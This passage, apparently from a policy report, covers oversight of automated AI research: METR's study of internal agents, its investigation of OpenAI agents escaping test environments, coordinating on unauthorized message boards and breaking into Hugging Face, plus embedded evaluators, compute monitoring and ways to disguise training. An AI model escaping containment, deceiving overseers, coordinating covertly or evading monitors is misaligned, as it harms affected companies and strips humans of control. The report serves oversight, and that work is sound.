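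According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Tests of public models alone could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends partly on what agents are allowed to do inside a company and how well the company monitors them.

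In the study, METR also obtained statements about automation from the companies. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that "AI assistance is used in practically all parts of the company" and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said that its staff use AI "to different degrees". Both statements confirm wide use but don't measure it. METR was studying misalignment, and a study of acceleration would have needed spending figures and experiment records.

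The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, apart from omissions marked in the text, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust a company's account of itself. The report came out in May, about two months after the study ended, so a monitor who relied on such reports would learn about a sudden acceleration late.

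### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate while its own inquiry was under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states the terms of the investigation unusually clearly.

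Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did during the attack, but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

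On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out many agents that had used the message board to plan together. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly and provided an overlapping set of 1,196. In total, the investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, about a fifth of which were in the first set. METR does not suggest that OpenAI was hiding the rest, but a single visit would have produced a far less complete account.

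METR then tested the new set of transcripts for gaps. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From the share it found, it estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator of automated research could similarly pick finished improvements at random and try to trace each one to its source in the company's experiment logs.

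The records were far too long for people to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators instead used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

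METR considered these AI readers unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive act was malicious. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that METR staff would have noticed if it had.

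This matters for monitoring an intelligence explosion because an automated laboratory would produce many more records than this incident did. Evaluators could give the same records to models from two companies and compare what each finds, though a laboratory would probably object to showing its records to a rival's model. Evaluators could also plant known events in the records and count how many the AI readers find.

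OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear word for word in the public version. The public version was still 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account of the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

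METR took no payment, but its dependence on the company still affected its report. It acknowledges that it worried a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced what it wrote and redacted. It stands by its substantive conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. He wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if they refused.

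The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

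### Promises of employee-like access

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, whose causes arose much earlier in development. The argument is even stronger for research automation, because a laboratory's research speed is not a property of any one model and so cannot be measured by testing a finished one.

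On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. These are outside examiners who work inside a laboratory with continuing access to its systems and records. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment that day and promised "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" soon afterward.

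Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI replied that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Approval of new firms' reports matters because the field needs new firms, and a firm's first report may decide whether it gets a second contract.

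A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. That autumn, METR used internal data to find a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, a figure no outsider could have produced from public information. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

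OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has provisionally agreed to test its monitors again. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

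None of the four organizations is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI's research is going or how much of it AI does. If research at OpenAI accelerated sharply while the models behaved well, all four could complete their work without reporting the acceleration. They could use their existing access to make such a measurement with little extra effort. METR, for example, will already be sampling training records and could also ask how much compute OpenAI now needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

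The access is also narrower than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query unfinished models and see training data and results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), evaluators approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

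Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The lack of Slack access may be the most serious limit on studying automation. Anthropic reconstructed its research work from Slack messages when it built its R&D Automation Index, and an evaluator without Slack could not do the same at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

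Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The terms do include one valuable protection: OpenAI may redact evidence for confidentiality, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees tell it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

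### Governments and legislatures

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who can test advanced models, but neither can force a company to cooperate. Both rely on agreements, which tend to cover models that a company is preparing to release. The British institute could warn the prime minister about powerful models that companies use only internally, but it cannot demand access to them.

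The EU's AI Office has more authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are large enough to matter even to the biggest developers. The office's weak point is that it remains unsettled how far the law covers a model its developer never releases. A company could contest this in court for years, far longer than an intelligence explosion might take.

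AI companies and President Trump agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. CNBC quotes it as encouraging each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors and interpret the accord themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as having agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", which need not cover the pace of research.

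State legislators have also taken up outside auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a channel for complaints about them. A register could help expose bad auditors over time, but it would not give auditors more access.

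Lawsuits are another way to scrutinize AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over records and its staff to testify under oath, which no evaluator can do. But it usually starts after the damage is done and can take years.

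### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require certain AI companies to let outsiders work inside them, either to audit their research or to supervise it. On supervision, they cite *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the legal scholar Peter Wills. An auditor compares a company's conduct with its claims or with a standard and then reports, whereas a supervisor stays at the company, asks for whatever information seems important at the time, and can require changes before anyone has broken a specific rule. This flexibility would be useful for automated research, where the right measure to watch may change within a year.

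They point to two American models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The inspectors can go anywhere in the plant without notice, and the commission can order it to shut down. The Comptroller's office keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. Much of what the examiners learn is confidential by law, so a bank can admit a weakness to them without alarming its depositors.

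If AI agents took over the choice of experiments at an AI company, an embedded supervisor could similarly learn of it that same week, even if the company never published it. The supervisor would not have to negotiate access to each document or worry about being invited back. Confidentiality would make companies more open with the supervisor, but the public would be unable to judge whether the supervisor was doing a good job.

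The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nuclear plants change slowly, and inspectors check them against detailed licences. AI research has no such licence. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of frontier AI have no generally accepted, detailed criteria, and no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. A supervisor who found that AI did 60 per cent of the research would have no rule for deciding whether that was too much.

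Bank examiners can compare many similar banks that keep accounts in a standard form. A supervisor of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to compare, and they still define automation differently. Automated research is also harder to observe than a nuclear reactor, which an inspector can examine in person. AI agents may be running research in several data centres at once, possibly in different countries, and the inspector would see them only through logs that the company's own systems produce.

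Supervisors do not always use their legal powers. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to get the bank to fix them in time. The final run on the bank took about two days. In an intelligence explosion, a supervisor might also have to act on incomplete evidence, against a company that could argue that a rival or a foreign government was moving just as fast. Written rules specifying what triggers action would reduce the temptation to wait.

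### Payment, expertise and secrecy

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be gentle, even if the fee does not depend on the result, because the client can hire someone else next time. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than an audit fee if a harsh finding damaged the partnership.

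In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

Nonprofit groups such as METR avoid taking fees, but they still depend on companies for access and sometimes for compute. METR used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which is as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost. An evaluator that relied on donations could not often buy that much AI analysis.

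The nuclear and banking regulators also get most of their money from the firms they supervise, but the law sets the charges, and a plant or bank cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. AI could have the same separation without a full supervisory agency. Developers would pay a compulsory levy into a fund, and an independent board would use the fund to assign evaluators and buy their compute.

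Such a board would still have few people to choose from. METR alone has examined four companies' internal agents, investigated the Hugging Face attack and measured research at Anthropic, and it is now an embedded evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A blind spot in its methods would affect most of the public evidence. Many other qualified people hold shares in the companies they would assess, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with such shares from leading an audit but let them contribute on narrow technical points if they disclose their holdings.

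Capture can also happen without money. Evaluators who share an office with researchers for years may come to see problems as the researchers do, and some will hope the laboratory hires them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another site after a fixed number of years. Rotation is harder in AI, because a newcomer needs months to understand a laboratory's systems and there may be nobody to take over.

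Protecting companies' secrets makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed barring a person embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This rule is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows two companies' plans could leak one to the other even by accident, but it means that each laboratory needs its own team. According to Reuters, the negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, which could discourage employees from speaking openly.

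Better tools could protect some secrets without such rules. Evaluators can work on monitored devices in the company's building, or different members of a team can see different parts of the evidence. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested a method in which an evaluator runs tests inside a protected area of a chip, so that the evaluator cannot see the model and the company cannot see the tests. So far they have tried it only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

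None of this makes it much easier to publish findings. The information outsiders need to judge a risk is often information a company considers a valuable secret, and for the acceleration of AI research the two overlap almost completely, as Anthropic's redactions showed. The overall speed-up and the share of work done by AI reveal much less than the experiments behind them. An evaluator could publish those two figures and let a second, separately chosen team examine the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules. The second team would publish only whether it agreed and by how much its own estimate differed.

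## Oversight of computing power

Evaluators inside a laboratory see only what the company agrees to show them, but a government could track the company's chips without asking for its experiment logs.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gave the first full account of compute as a point of control. It gives four reasons to focus on chips. Large AI projects are detectable, since they often need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller or government can withhold them, while it is much harder to restrict access to an algorithm or a trained model. They are quantifiable, so an inspector can count them and calculate how many operations they can perform. Finally, a few firms dominate key steps in making them.

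These properties make it easier to find out who has chips than to find out what the chips are doing. Different observers also see different things:

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | How many chips they sold, of which type, and to whom | Resale, and what the buyer runs |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Who uses which chips and when, with power, temperature and network traffic | The purpose of a customer's work |
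| Power companies | The electricity use of a whole site | The number and type of chips, and individual jobs |
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment and waste heat | Anything indoors, and well-hidden sites |
| Governments | All of the above if the law allows, plus export records, inspections and intelligence | Whatever none of these sources records |

An observer can roughly estimate the number of chips at a site from its power use. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips. To estimate the site's computing power, the observer also has to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt.

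Data-centre operators have the best view of the chips in use, but they are not always independent of AI developers. Google, for example, develops AI models and runs the data centres where it trains them. If a rule relied on operators to report suspicious work, a company like Google would be reporting on itself.

### Counting chips

Governments could start counting chips right away if inspectors were allowed into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

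Counting chips remotely is less ready for use. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs more secure chips than those in use now.

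One recommendation is to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres. A country can hide a data centre or spread its chips over many buildings, but nearly all advanced chips pass through the same few factories. Millions of chips have already left those factories, though, and inspectors would have to trace them after the fact.

### Telling what the chips are doing

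Training and inference use electricity differently. In training, a chip runs the model forward to get an answer, then backward to work out how to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, often about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle.

Researchers can already tell training, inference and non-AI work apart on small numbers of chips. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. A classifier identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

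*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on machines with up to eight chips, its accuracy was 98.2 per cent. On the hardest workloads, including disguised ones, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also relies on the operator being unable to falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require extra security in the hardware.

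The false alarm rate was about 3 per cent, so a monitor who checked 10,000 genuine inference jobs would wrongly flag about 300 of them. Each alarm would need a second check, perhaps by an inspector who can see the job's records.

A single meter for a whole site would be easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which such a meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Because the method detects the regular cycle in the power used for training, other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false alarm. The method has not yet been tested on a real data centre.

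A monitor can also ask the operator what each chip is running and check whether the chip's electrical signal matches. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that is trained only on the declared work and flags anything different, so the monitor doesn't need to list in advance every kind of work an operator might conceal.

None of these tests distinguishes automated research from other work, which is the distinction that matters most for monitoring it. An AI agent that designs experiments and a chatbot that answers customers both run inference, perhaps with the same model on the same chips. A small experiment and a small commercial training job may also produce the same signal. To tell them apart, a monitor needs to know who started each job and why. As of 2026, researchers can separate training from inference in the laboratory, but recognizing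 automated research still depends on company records.

### Stopping a workload

Operators can already end a job, close a customer's account or cut the power to a building, but it is harder to quickly stop only the work that needs to stop. If AI researchers share chips with a service that hospitals use, a government will hesitate to shut down the whole site. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to pause particular AI R&D workloads and agreeing on emergency procedures with operators and AI companies in advance. A company could give research agents their own accounts and chips, so that one command could stop them all.

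Controls built into the chips are much further off. In one design, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence. This would work even if the operator refused to cooperate, but only if the operator could not tamper with the chip. No AI chip is yet known to be secure enough to resist tampering by a determined government.

Scher and Thiergart consider a simpler restriction promising, in which a group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything else. The slow connection could carry text but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange in a large training run. The restriction would probably require only small changes to existing equipment. But it would do little to slow automated research in software, because automated researchers can exchange ideas as text and many experiments fit on 128 chips.

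### What a training threshold misses

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's law uses the same threshold from January 2027. A federal order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until the government rescinded it in January 2025.

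Such a threshold works well for identifying large training runs. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations. Few companies have that many chips, and a run of that length is hard to hide from the operator.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss large amounts of compute used for small experiments. A company could run 1,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each and use as much compute as one run at the threshold, but each would be a thousand times too small to count. Experiments seem to have used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the threshold probably applies to the smaller part of it.

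Automated AI researchers do not count toward California's threshold while they only run finished models. Running them also takes relatively few operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2×10^11 operations per token. If each AI researcher writes 500,000 tokens a day, a million of them would need about 4×10^25 operations a year, not counting the text they read. That is less than half of California's threshold, for a workforce far larger than any laboratory's human staff.

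Better software also erodes the threshold. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example of an intelligence explosion, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fall in two years to

10^26 / 2^(24/4.5) ≈ 2.5×10^24

At a steady rate of improvement, the computing power required would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. But in the same example, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, so the fortyfold gain would take only about 14 and a half months. Less than three months later, the requirement would be about 2×10^23. If efficiency instead grows threefold a year, as slower estimates suggest, the requirement after two years would still be about 1.1×10^25.

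The leading developers may stay above the threshold because they keep training larger models. The threshold is more likely to miss companies that trail them, or a leader that deliberately trains a smaller model to avoid regulation. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a limit of 2.5×10^24 FLOP would cover it. Their proposed treaty also restricts research, because a cap on training compute alone would not stop software from improving.

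### Watching the split

A threshold on a company's total research compute over a year would count the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers. It would show which companies have the means to automate research, but not whether they are doing so. To find out whether they are, a regulator needs to know how each company divides its chips among training, experiments, running its own AI researchers and serving customers.

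Suppose that a company with 100,000 chips raises the number running automated researchers from 5,000 to 30,000 in three months while its service to customers stays the same. A chip count would show no change, but a monthly report on how the chips are used would show a major shift toward automated research. Data-centre operators could help verify these reports because they know the total chip-hours, so a company could not understate one use without overstating another.

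A company could still mislabel its research agents as customer service, but an auditor could check for this by picking jobs at random and tracing each one to the person or agent that started it. Job records would also be necessary if a government wanted to change the kind of research a company does. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose responding to severe risks by encouraging companies to move resources from the most dangerous research to safer work. A power meter could not detect such a move, since an AI safety experiment uses chips in much the same way as one that makes models more capable.

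Capping the split of chips between AI researchers and experiments is harder than reporting it, because efficiency gains could soon offset the cap. In the simple model where AI labour and experiments matter equally and ρ, the measure of how easily one replaces the other, is 0, research is fastest when each gets half of the chips. If a cap limited AI researchers to 10 per cent and experiments got the rest, research would run at 60 per cent of the maximum pace. The company would recover its old pace once it could run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, this would take less than seven months.

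A cap on compute for experiments would have more effect if experiments are the main limit on research. With plentiful AI labour and a ρ of −0.2, halving that compute would almost halve the pace of research. But if small experiments remain informative as models grow, better software would weaken this cap too. A regulator would need to know which input is scarce before choosing what to cap, and to revise the cap as software improved.

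### What full verification would take

Rival governments would want stronger proof than company reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an inspector would have to establish: that a country's declared work matches what its chips did, that this work follows the rules, that the chips in known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would do so wherever checking was hardest.

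Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

| Layer | How it works | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they used | Far more secure chips, perhaps replacing existing ones | Some features exist, new ones would take several years |
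| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | New devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest versions | Estimates range from several months to about two years |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors check whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Up to one sensor per chip, and secure computers to repeat samples of the work | Simple sensors could take months, but the analysis is unfinished |
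| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Protection, rewards and regular contact with inspectors | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to staff and an agreed list of subjects | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies look for violations with or without cooperation | Existing spies and surveillance | Already available |

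In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect that a secure processor attached to an existing chip would probably take less than two years to design and test. Fitting it to the chips already in use would come after that.

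The sensor layer depends on "compute accounting". The operator declares every job, inspectors rerun random pieces of the work to check the results, and sensors show how busy the chips were. The more of the chips' activity the declared jobs explain, the less room there is for secret work, but even a small unexplained share of a large cluster can be a lot of computing. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors cannot account for 5 per cent of them, the unexplained hours are enough for about 5×10^24 operations on H100s. After two years of efficiency gains at the pace above, that would be twice the amount needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

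The chips' own records could be more exact, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features in major manufacturers' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the easiest oversight measures to start, but automating AI research would make them less effective. A large secret project would normally involve many people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If AI systems took over the research, a company might need only a few trusted managers and some technicians who did not know what the chips were running.

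Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make difficult assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. They mainly propose a neutral data centre that two countries would build and guard together. Each country's own data centres would produce a short code for every piece of data they used. The code would not reveal the data, but when the country later brought the data to the neutral centre, the code would prove that nobody had changed it. The other country could then run secret tests there and learn only whether the work had followed the rules.

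Even if the whole system were ready in two or three years, that would be longer than the 17 months software progress could take to reach ten times its starting pace. If an explosion began before the equipment was ready, governments would have to rely on inspectors, informants and company records. A government that supervises only its own companies is in a better position, because it can enter their buildings and punish false statements. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace missing technology.

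### When compute is not the binding input

Compute oversight can slow an intelligence explosion only to the extent that faster research requires more compute. The evidence on this is mixed. If small experiments are informative enough, an automated laboratory could keep speeding up its research with the chips it already has.

If better software made research faster and faster, inspectors would still count the same chips every month. Taking away half of the chips would have a limited effect, because once software efficiency had doubled, the laboratory could again run as many AI researchers and small experiments as before, although each further improvement might be harder to find. Switching off all the chips would still stop the AI researchers, whatever else was limiting their work. Controlling compute is therefore a more reliable way to stop automated research in an emergency than to set its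 speed.

### Privacy, evasion and abuse

Power readings do not reveal a customer's data or a company's algorithms, but a rival could use them to learn when a large training run has begun. Stronger checks need access to code, models and data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents new verification tools as a way to make AI governance credible without exposing these secrets. A neutral data centre would reduce the exposure, but it would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Limiting checks to large data centres protects most ordinary users. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months.

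Distributed training makes this limit harder to enforce. If several sites with 5,000 chips each can train one model together, inspectors may have to monitor all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would go much further and forbid groups of more than 16 H100s, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second, even 16 of them could write as much in a day as 1,400 AI researchers, so no practical size limit would exclude all AI labour. But such a small site would have little compute left for experiments, so its researchers could test few of their ideas.

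Operators can also disguise training, but this may take much more compute. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the only effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company racing its rivals, but a government with many spare chips might accept it. Combining power readings with informants and inspections would make cheating riskier, because the people who arranged the disguise could reveal it.

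The most serious objection is that whoever can restrict or shut down chips could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. If chips needed licences to keep working, whoever issued the licences could also disable another country's AI. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Another, which Baker and colleagues describe, is to let a country's own designated chips issue its licences while inspectors observe. The inspectors would then know which chips were running, which would help them find violations, but they could not turn the chips off to stop one.

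## Thresholds, pacing rules and pauses

Inspectors who can count chips and evaluators who can read a laboratory's logs still need to know when to step in and what to order. A limit on automated research therefore needs a trigger, an action and an enforcer. The trigger is the measurement or event that brings the limit into force, such as a model becoming able to replace a research team. The action is what the company must then do, such as tighten its security, move chips to other work or stop training. The enforcer is whoever can make the company comply.

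By 2026 the leading AI companies had put triggers in writing. The actions were often vague, and each company enforced its own limits.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (current version effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version) are voluntary policies that set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Each has one threshold for what AI can do and another for how fast research is going.

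| Company | Trigger for ability | Trigger for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
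| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

Anthropic explains its speed trigger with an example. In a normal year, compute might grow threefold and algorithms might become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of software progress in one. On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would mean an annual gain of about 59,000-fold. Research could accelerate a great deal before it reached OpenAI's trigger. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so it would have to decide case by case.

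Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without much AI help and with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. These conditions guard against a false alarm from one unusually good model, but they leave Anthropic a lot of discretion in making a comparison that nobody can yet make precisely. The trigger also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in autumn 2026 gives the company reason to explain why the acceleration would not reach twofold.

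In February 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below an earlier version of the threshold, but warned that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been reached. In July it judged Claude Opus 5 to be below the current version.

OpenAI's threshold has had less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist. AI systems already beat people at some research tasks, so without a definition OpenAI could say either that the threshold is far away or that a model has partly crossed it.

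Anthropic would not be obliged to slow down if it crossed its threshold. It plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports with outside review. It recommends more for the industry, including a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Fortune (2025) also reported that, under the 2025 framework, OpenAI might consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

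### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. If it could not put the required safeguards in place, it would have to hold back. Its rewritten policy of 24 February 2026 removed this commitment and made some others depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

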